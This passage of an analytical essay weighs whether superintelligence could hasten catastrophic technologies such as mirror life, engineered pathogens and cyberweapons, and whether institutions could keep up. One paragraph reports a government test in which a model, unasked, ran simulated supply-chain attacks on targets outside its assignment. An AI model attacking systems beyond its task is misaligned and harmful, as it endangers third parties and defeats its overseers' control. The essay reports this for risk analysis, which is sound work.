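In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Ting Zhu (2025) replied that mirror organisms lie "well beyond the reach of present-day science". Zhu works on mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, so he knows the difficulties first-hand but also has a stake in the research. His group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, and is still years from success. Researchers cannot yet assemble even a normal living cell from its parts.

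This evidence is only a limited rebuttal, because the *Science* group also said that mirror life was probably at least a decade away. Two of its members, writing for Think Global Health, estimated 10 to 30 years. Both sides want useful work on mirror molecules to continue, since they last longer in the body and may make good drugs. They disagree mainly about when to impose limits. Zhu would make the first normal cell assembled from biological parts a checkpoint and write the rules then, when more is known. He argues that if limits were set earlier, governments would have to restrict research in every field to guard against distant dangers.

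In the RAND research institute's report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject this kind of adaptive governance. They expect few reliable warning signs, and think containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Zhu's checkpoint would be such a sign, but it helps only if the first mirror cell comes long after the first normal synthetic cell. AI could shorten that gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that experts expect AI to help overcome present obstacles to making mirror molecules. Treaties take years to negotiate, so starting early seems wise even if the danger turns out to be small.

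Other critics doubt that mirror bacteria would thrive in the wild. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) models their competition with existing microbes and finds that they might face severe limits, because much of the available food has the wrong handedness for them and established species already compete for the rest. Contributors to the technical report behind the *Science* article answered a similar argument on Hypothesis, a website for annotating papers. They wrote that microbes in surface waters, active soils and living tissue often die from predation, viruses or immune attack, so an organism that escaped all three could gain more than it lost through poor food.

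Neither side has observed a mirror bacterium, and nobody should make one to settle the question. *Microbial Primer*, a short review of the subject, suggests indirect tests. Researchers could grow ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients and see how well they adapt, since these bacteria would face the same mismatch as mirror bacteria living on normal food. Researchers could also measure how far existing predators and immune defences depend on handedness. Poor growth and defences that work regardless of handedness would suggest a lower risk, and would be much more persuasive than another model.

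#### What governments and scientists have done

In February 2025 scientists, funders and policymakers met at Asilomar in California, and nearly 100 of them endorsed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The two *Science* authors wrote afterwards in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. The July 2026 American policy counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so the US government now refuses to fund it, although it funded work towards that goal in 2019. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to go further by committing clearly never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and by working with other countries, above all China.

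This is encouraging evidence for Ćirković's view that researchers can spot a black ball before anyone draws it. It is also an unusually easy case. The danger was distant, few laboratories were interested, the work was expensive, and Adamala and colleagues could say that mirror bacteria offered little benefit that chemists could not get in other ways. A profitable technology would be much harder to give up. Scientists have so far managed to separate the useful techniques from the harmful ones fairly well for mirror life, although the mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that the two lie so close together that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs".

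### Atomically precise manufacturing and cyberattack

Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions. A mature version might make medicines, computer chips and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It might also make drones, mirror bacteria or non-biological devices that copy themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some form of it must be possible because living cells contain molecular machines that assemble proteins. But cells work in water with a limited set of materials, and a device that could make almost any stable structure would have to do far more.

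The best-known fear is "grey goo", self-copying machines that consume the environment. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, objects to the ridicule of this idea. He thinks something like it has happened at least twice on Earth, when life began and when microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen. These examples show that replicators can transform a planet, but both took a very long time, so they don't show that replicators could do it before anyone responded. Nobody knows how the machines would work, so nobody can say what a defence would look like.

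Cyberattacks are much less speculative. Nielsen lists electricity, banking, supply chains and nuclear forces among the systems that a large enough breach could disable or hand to an attacker. Most deaths would be indirect, because a city without power soon loses clean water, refrigeration and hospital care. But people usually restore service within days or weeks, and damaged software leaves the land, the population and most machinery intact. To reach Bostrom's threshold, an attack would have to keep much of the world's infrastructure down for years or set off something worse, such as a nuclear war.

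AI models have become much better at breaking into computers. In September 2026, *The Next Web* published *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, which described a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute gave a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a task in a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust, on targets outside its assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. The model wasn't asked to carry out these attacks, so the result is relevant to controlling AI as well as to human misuse of it. A simulation is still a poor guide to whether anyone could shut down a well-defended power grid, because engineers there would be working to stop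 the attack.

### Has AI made biological weapons easier to get?

Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, cheap instructions that a person of ordinary education and means could follow to do catastrophic damage. He says nobody knows of one today, but suspects that people will eventually find some and that superintelligence would speed up the search. AI could raise the danger by inventing new recipes and by helping unskilled people use dangerous methods that already exist. Nearly all the evidence so far is about the second.

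The best experiment is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 76 could use the internet without AI, and 77 could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They got goals but no instructions for five tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

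Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on some parts of the work. 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the other group, and they got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

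Only nine people finished the core work, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. On the main result alone, AI might have cut the success rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial is still evidence against the idea that a chatbot of that period could turn a beginner into a competent virologist. The models often gave wrong answers on the more technical tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, and no comparable trial of the 2026 models seems to have appeared. The volunteers also had only eight weeks, while a determined group could take years.

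AI may help skilled groups more than beginners. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its safety report *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic assesses help with novel chemical and biological weapons separately from help with known ones, and it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and it is compatible with the trial. In the Type-1 arithmetic, a model that mainly helps skilled groups raises their chance of success more than it raises the number of people who could try. The argument about superintelligence depends most on novel weapons, for which the evidence is weakest.

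For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology and biosecurity experts to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted strong safeguards, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Over ten years, a yearly chance of 0.3% amounts to about 3%, and 1.5% to about 14%.

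Most of those experts expected such a test result no earlier than 2030, but a model seems to have achieved it by April 2025. A few months later, volunteers in the study by Hong and colleagues gained little from models of the same generation. High scores on written problems may therefore be a less reliable sign of danger than the experts assumed, and their 1.5% forecast may be too high for the models they had in mind. The forecast also concerns a much smaller disaster than this argument requires. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people would have to kill about 12,000 times as many to reach Bostrom's threshold.

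### When more effort helps the defender

The offence-defence balance compares what an attacker must spend to do a given amount of harm with what a defender must spend to prevent it. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that this balance can shift as both sides invest more, even when neither outpaces the other. In their models of ground invasion and of cyberattack, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. In a ground invasion, a small army cannot cover a long border, so adding troops on both sides at first helps the invader push more troops through the gaps. The gaps close once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border.

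The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the ones it finds and the defender misses, which number 100p(1 − p) on average. If p is 10%, the attacker has 9 usable flaws. At 50% it has 25, at 90% it has 9 again, and at 99% it has about one. In this simple model, AI that made both sides better at finding flaws would make software less safe for a while and eventually much safer.

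That calculation assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If it repairs only a fraction r of them, the attacker has 100p(1 − rp) usable flaws. When r is a half or less, this number keeps rising as p increases, so better searching on both sides always helps the attacker. If r is a half, the attacker has about 10 usable flaws when p is 10% and 50 when both sides find every flaw.

Software companies can often send a repair to millions of phones within a day, and most owners don't have to do anything. No one can protect people from a new disease that quickly. AI speeds up discovery more than the other steps, but discovery is only a small part of biological defence. Even if AI designed a perfect vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to test it, manufacture billions of doses and persuade everyone to accept one, while the disease kept spreading.

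The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Power stations and hospitals run old equipment that they can't easily switch off for repairs, so the most important software is often the slowest to improve. And some biological defences work without changing anyone's body. Clean air in a building lowers the risk from many germs, and the owner can install the equipment years before an attack. This is a strong reason to spend on clean air and masks as well as on faster vaccines.

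The main argument that AI will favour defenders is that they have more resources. Far more people want to prevent disasters than to cause them, and they control most of the money, laboratories and computing power. Software firms can have AI search their code before they release it, which gives them the first chance to find and fix flaws. AI developers can give trusted defenders a new model before releasing it to the public. In biology, the same tools that might help an attacker could help thousands of scientists detect outbreaks and design treatments.

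I find this convincing for most software, provided that owners actually install the repairs.

Outnumbering attackers helps defenders less in biology, where one successful release could be enough and the defence has to reach almost everyone. It helps least against mirror life, because people couldn't protect every ecosystem however much they spent.

### A bet that nobody can settle

Forecasts of these disasters are hard to check even after the deadline has passed. In the early 2000s Martin Rees predicted that bioterror or "bioerror", meaning an accident, would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks such fears are usually exaggerated, bet against him.

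Covid-19 then killed more than a million people before the deadline. Rees was right if the virus escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker was right if it passed naturally from animals to humans. Investigators still disagree about which happened, and the evidence is incomplete and politically sensitive. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden, or a government that wanted to conceal an accident, could deliberately create the same uncertainty.

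A clear result would not have proved much either, just as the lack of a nuclear war since 1945 proves little about the risk of one. If one person puts the yearly chance of a biological disaster like the one Rees predicted at 1% and another at 5%, 18 years without one favour the lower estimate by only about two to one. A laboratory origin for Covid-19 would be stronger evidence for Rees, but it would be evidence about accidents, and we would learn little from it about how many people want to start a plague or whether AI could help them.

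## How much would superintelligence speed up dangerous inventions?

Nobody has yet made mirror bacteria, a general-purpose molecular assembler or a pathogen that combines all the worst properties. Premise 2 is that superintelligence would make such things possible within years. The most detailed argument for it is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where MacAskill and Moorhouse compare how fast human and AI research effort are growing. They then discount the difference because each additional researcher achieves less than the last.

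### The century-in-a-decade calculation

The effective number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. Economists often measure technological progress by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and equipment. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, this productivity grows by 1.25% a year. Keeping progress at roughly the same pace between 1930 and 2020 required about a twentyfold increase in the number of researchers.

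AI research effort is growing much faster. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in early 2025, developers were increasing the computing power used to train their largest models about 4.5-fold each year. Better algorithms were also cutting the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by about two thirds each year. Together, these trends are equivalent to increasing training compute more than tenfold each year.

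Developers can use that gain to make a model of fixed ability cheaper to run, and the cost also falls about tenfold a year. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text). Less than three years later, a better model cost about four cents. The computing power available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year, so companies could run 10 × 2.5 = 25 times as many copies each year.

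Dividing a yearly increase of 2,400% by one of 4%, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research effort is growing about 600 times faster than human research effort. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of about 80, since AI effort doubles roughly every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years. By either measure, AI would do nearly all research soon after reaching parity, the point at which it contributes as much as people do. They think AI will probably reach parity within two decades, and perhaps within a few years.

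Twenty-five times as many researchers would not make discoveries 25 times as fast. Some would duplicate one another's work, so MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. Researchers also tend to find the easy ideas first, which makes each further step harder. The model combines both effects:

growth rate of technology = α × S<sup>0.75</sup> × A<sup>−2.4</sup>

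Here S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. A century of progress in ten years requires technology to grow by 12.5% a year instead of 1.25%.

1. To speed up progress tenfold at once, the world needs 10<sup>1/0.75</sup>, or about 21.5, times as many researchers.
2. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as quickly. To keep up, the number of researchers must grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by 1.4<sup>10</sup>, or about 29, over the decade.
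3. The total increase is 21.5 × 29, or about 620-fold.

An overnight 21.5-fold jump in research effort is unrealistic. If effort instead grows smoothly from parity, it has to double about every year, for a total increase of about a thousandfold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario easily exceeds this. In it, training runs stop growing, but algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and computing power for running models doubles each year, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in the decade after parity. In the model, that is enough for about three centuries of progress. (A later passage in the paper gives ten billion-fold for this case, which doesn't match the paper's table.)

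Research also needs laboratories and people to work in them. In another version of the model, thinking counts for 70% of research effort, and physical labour and equipment for 30%. If the physical part doesn't grow, the first step requires 80 times as many AI researchers, and their number must then grow by about 57% a year. The total increase is about 7,400-fold, and MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000-fold. Their conservative scenario still provides a thousand times more than that.

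This margin relies on a formula that economists fitted to a roughly twentyfold rise in researchers, and there is no evidence that it holds for a ten-million-fold rise. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what would happen if researchers ran out of tasks they could do in parallel, so that each tenfold increase in their number added only a fixed amount to the pace. The ten-million-fold increase would then make progress only about 13 times faster by the end of the decade. They concede that their case "no longer seems clear" under this assumption. If AI effort grew steadily, the average speed-up would be about sevenfold, so the decade would bring about 70 years of progress, or less if ideas also became harder to find. That would miss their target but still be fast enough for premise 2.

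### Three kinds of explosion

Writers often use "intelligence explosion" for several processes that can happen separately. In a **software feedback loop**, AI improves the algorithms behind AI, and the improved AI then improves those algorithms further, without any new chips. In a **technology explosion**, AI researchers speed up invention in other fields, such as biology and materials science. In an **industrial explosion**, robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, so physical output grows without more human workers.

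MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that a software feedback loop would keep accelerating. Their conservative scenario leaves the loop out, so their claim about a century of technological progress in a decade does not depend on it. The loop matters more for timing, because if it works, AI could go from matching human researchers to far exceeding them very quickly, and people would have less warning.

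They expect an industrial explosion to start slowly, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. In one example, an automated factory takes two years to build, and three-quarters of such factories are building others. The number of factories would then double about every two and a half years. Fruit flies can double their mass in less than a week, which suggests that growth might eventually become far faster. But fruit flies grow on food that other organisms made, whereas a factory needs mines, refineries and chip plants, which would all have to expand too.

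Premise 2 requires a technology explosion only in fields that could produce a catastrophic weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate is an average over all technology, so it is only a rough guide to the danger. They argue that mathematics, computer science and simulation could sustain a high average even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress. A century of that kind of progress might produce very few weapons, but one very fast decade in microbiology could lead to a catastrophe even if most technology advanced at its usual pace.

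An industrial explosion would matter mainly for drones and nuclear weapons, because someone has to build each one.

### How far AI had automated research by late 2026

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about software. The research organisation METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

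That figure has a wide plausible range, from about 5 to 61 hours. The horizon falls to about 70 minutes if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its test suite, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats values above 16 hours as unreliable, so the measure is least reliable for the most capable models.

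AI companies' figures suggest that AI research and development is being automated rapidly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collect several of these figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI carried out under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reports that nearly every part of the company uses AI assistance.

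These figures are hard for outsiders to check, and they measure activity more directly than progress. A company can produce much more code without making discoveries much faster. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that reaching that point is not inevitable.

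#### Would the software loop sustain itself?

Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million expert researchers, about twice the number of people who do research worldwide. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI could generate each day by the 500,000 or so that they assume a day of expert research takes. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

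Whether this workforce's progress would keep accelerating depends on *r*, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If *r* is above 1, each improvement adds enough research capacity to make the next one come sooner, and if it is below 1, progress slows. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. On the average figures, the first doubling takes four and a half months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. AI software would then be improving ten times as fast as now within about a year and a half.

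But the plausible ranges for two of the three areas extend below 1, so the data do not rule out a loop that dies away. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew quickly, and some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on that growth. Researchers test new algorithms by training models with them. If these tests must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests software alone could not cause an explosion.

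*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the feedback from AI progress to AI research is "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration. The paper measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By its rough calculation, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high.

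The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on the assumption that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have grown at the same rate. If efficiency had grown 1.4 times as fast as effort, the threshold would be about 11%. Cunningham and colleagues say the feedback seems to be getting stronger. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' calculation of what would happen once AI can do all of the research.

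Forecasters disagree about when that will be. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. The AI Futures Project expects faster change in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The group titled its November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

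### The case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that runaway self-improvement is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not supplied the very strong evidence it needs. His reasons for doubt are that ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up the rest, and physical resources eventually run short. He also points out that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest improvements in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting.

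Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve, because more of the work gets lost or repeated as a company adds AI agents and computing power to a problem. It still predicts momentous changes.

These objections to the software loop are serious, but they are weaker against the claim about a technology explosion, because MacAskill and Moorhouse already allow for ideas becoming harder to find. Their main estimate also assumes that better software adds more AI researchers, without assuming that they are smarter, so it largely avoids Thorstad's point about performance. However, relying on more researchers makes the estimate more vulnerable to the problem of dividing research among millions of workers.

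Even a brief acceleration in general progress may be enough to produce a dangerous invention. Most biologists do not look for ways to kill people, so some lethal discoveries may still be easy to make, even if useful ones have become hard. Nobody can safely test this by searching for such discoveries.

#### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and getting organisations to adopt them. Factories gained relatively little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill have good reason to adopt AI even more slowly.

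Slow adoption is a strong objection to forecasts of sudden economic growth but a much weaker reply to premise 2, because one government or group can use a weapon before the technology behind it is widely adopted. Defenders do need wide adoption, so slow adoption could increase the danger.

Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does apply to weapons. They say that benchmark scores overstate how well AI does real work, much of which depends on knowledge that people gain only through practice. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, AI models gave volunteers little measurable help with the core tasks.

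Slow adoption could also delay weapons indirectly, by reducing the money available for AI research. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* describes such bottlenecks as structural and says that faster model development does not remove them. Local opposition can also hold up data-centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

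#### Experiments, materials and manufacture

Some steps in research take time however clever the researcher is. If such steps take up a tenth of a project's time, even instant thinking makes the project at most ten times faster. If they take up half, it can be at most twice as fast. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI that exceeds people in every field might not speed up technology much, because it takes time to run experiments, obtain specialised materials and comply with regulations.

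MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could choose better experiments, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. Their argument is convincing where the simulations are accurate, but researchers have to check the simulations against the real world, and they know least about things nobody has made before.

Weapon makers can skip some of the slow steps. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective, usually through years of trials on people, while a terrorist needs no approval and may not care about safety. But terrorists still have to find out whether their weapon works, and secrecy makes testing harder. In 1993 the cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo and apparently harmed nobody, partly because it had used a strain meant for vaccines, a mistake that better advice might have prevented.

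The bottleneck for nuclear weapons has been producing the uranium and plutonium. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to plants for doing this, and only a few percent went to the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb. Even if an AI had designed the bomb in an afternoon, most of the work would have remained, because the plants would still have had to be built and run.

The same comparison gives different answers for the other candidates.

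| Technology | What faster thinking could shorten | What would probably stay slow |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Finding flaws and writing the attack | Reaching isolated or unfamiliar equipment |
| Engineered pathogen | Design and the choice of experiments | Growing and testing the organism |
| Mirror life | Planning the chemistry | Making and assembling the parts of a cell |
| Nuclear weapons | Design, and possibly the search for easier production methods | Producing the materials |
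| Drone swarm | Control software | Manufacturing billions of drones |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Theory and simulation | Building the first working tools |

Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for cyberattacks, where nearly all the work is digital. It is fairly plausible for pathogens, because laboratories already have much of the equipment. For mirror life and atomically precise manufacturing, AI could save decades if the main obstacle is knowing what to do, but far less time if the main obstacle is a long series of experiments. The premise is least plausible for drones and nuclear weapons, where production is the slow part.

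People also choose what to invent. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, draws on the historian Alex Roland, who compares a technology to an open door that people can decline to walk through. They make one choice when they develop a weapon and another when they use it. If a weapon is so expensive that only a few governments could afford it, their refusal to pay might be enough to prevent it. But a dangerous biological method could come out of ordinary medical research, and then people who never intended to build a weapon would already have made the first choice.

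## Could institutions keep up?

Governments can forbid a dangerous line of research, pay for a defence against it, or agree with their rivals not to pursue it. Each of these takes time, and premise 4 is that governments would not have enough.

### The compressed century

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the inventions and events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. The first non-stop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty former colonies become independent and write constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

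Kennedy and his advisers would still think at the usual speed. In the first days of the real crisis, many of them favoured an air strike on the missile sites, but he eventually chose a naval blockade. His brother Robert, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

This is asymmetric acceleration in practice. People are slow partly because of biology and partly because of rules. In 2020 the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the first Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one cause was a requirement to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. British regulators authorised the same vaccine nine days before the Americans did, so procedure made some difference. But even if governments shorten notice periods,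 people will still need just as long to understand an unfamiliar danger.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express a similar idea as a subtraction:

G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t)

G is the gap between what AI systems can do that has serious consequences and the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and stop those systems. It grows if capability grows faster than control. A growing gap does not prove that control is inadequate, since the safeguards may have had a margin to spare, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. Neither capability nor control has an agreed measure. To show that control is inadequate, one has to show that a particular defence would come too late, not just that technology is outpacing the law.

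### Older versions of the worry

Lawyers have long complained that technology changes faster than the laws and social norms that govern it, which they call the **pacing problem**. Legislatures have many other things to do, and by the time they pass a law, the product they had in mind may be obsolete. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a technology explosion would make this problem ten times worse.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young, people could easily change its course but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Collingridge didn't think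 better forecasting would solve the dilemma. He advised people to prefer technologies they could later correct or abandon.

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on and hard to fix once the technology is established. Between these stages is a period when people understand the harm and can still fix it easily. Faster invention would shorten this period. Collingridge's advice to keep technologies easy to correct is also hard to follow with weapons, because nobody can recall a published recipe as a company recalls a faulty car.

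### How speed changes the risk

If a weapon arrives ten years before its defence, and each year in between carries a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of a disaster before the defence arrives is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%.

If everything except the attackers ran ten times faster, the gap would last one year and the risk would fall to about 1%, because the risk per calendar year would still be 1%. Speed alone can therefore make the world safer. But if the attackers also sped up tenfold, the one-year gap would carry the same 10% risk as before.

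Now suppose that only invention speeds up. Five weapons that would have arrived over a century arrive almost together, and people still need ten years to produce each defence. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 40%.

Five separate ten-year gaps spread over a century would also carry a total risk of 40%, so the acceleration described so far only packs a century's risk into a decade. It raises the total only if it also makes the gaps longer. There is good reason to think it would, because faster invention leaves less time to prepare. People often see a weapon coming and start on the defence early, as biologists have with mirror life. Suppose a defence takes 25 years and people get 15 years' warning, which leaves the original gap of ten years. If invention runs ten times faster but the defence still takes 25 years, the warning shrinks to 18 months and the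 gap grows to 23.5 years.

| What speeds up | Gaps | Length of each | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10 years | 10% |
| Everything except the attackers | 1 | 1 year | 1% |
| Only invention | 5 together | 10 years | 40% |
| Only invention, with less warning | 5 together | 23.5 years | 69% |

The 1% is made up, and the calculation treats the five dangers as independent. Overloaded institutions would do worse than the table suggests, because the same few officials and scientists would have to handle all five problems at once. But AI might help produce the defences, which would shorten the gaps. The result depends mainly on how quickly people can develop defences when they are in a hurry, and there is some historical evidence about that.

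### How long treaties have taken

The first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, opened for signature 23 years later, in July 1968. The United States had proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms, and five states had tested a bomb by the time the treaty opened. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them now, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and other efforts against proliferation.

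The treaty came late but still did some good, partly because nuclear weapons are hard to make. Inspectors can measure stocks of uranium and plutonium, and large enrichment plants are difficult to hide. Both superpowers also wanted to stop other countries from getting the weapons, and they could offer those countries help with civilian nuclear power in return.

Governments had much less success with germ weapons. They banned their use in 1925 but took until 1972 to agree on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or keeping them. The convention entered into force in 1975. It has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. Diplomats spent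 years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 on the grounds that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose companies' secrets. The first objection has some force, because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is the best example of success. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most spray cans that used them in 1978. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in May 1985, and governments signed the protocol in September 1987. That was 13 years after the first warning but only 28 months after the Antarctic report, and scientists had not yet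 firmly established the cause of the loss.

Several things made protecting the ozone layer easier than controlling weapons. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. Treaty members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. Governments could also tighten the limits as the science improved, without negotiating a new treaty each time. The damage was also gradual, and people can protect themselves with hats and sunscreen while the ozone recovers. Scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

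An engineered pathogen has almost none of these advantages. Making one needs no large plant, the same equipment is used for useful research, and one release could do the damage before any meeting took place. And if AI really drove a century of progress in a decade, even the 13 years that the ozone treaty took would be longer than that decade.

### What governments have done about AI so far

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to apply from August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. The technical standards that companies needed were late. According to *The National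 Law Review*, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the dates to December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal, and August 2028.

The delay is limited evidence about how well institutions can keep up with catastrophic weapons, because the rules most relevant to those weapons began to apply in August 2025. These rules require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Even so, they took effect more than four years after the proposal, and by then the models were very different from those of 2021.

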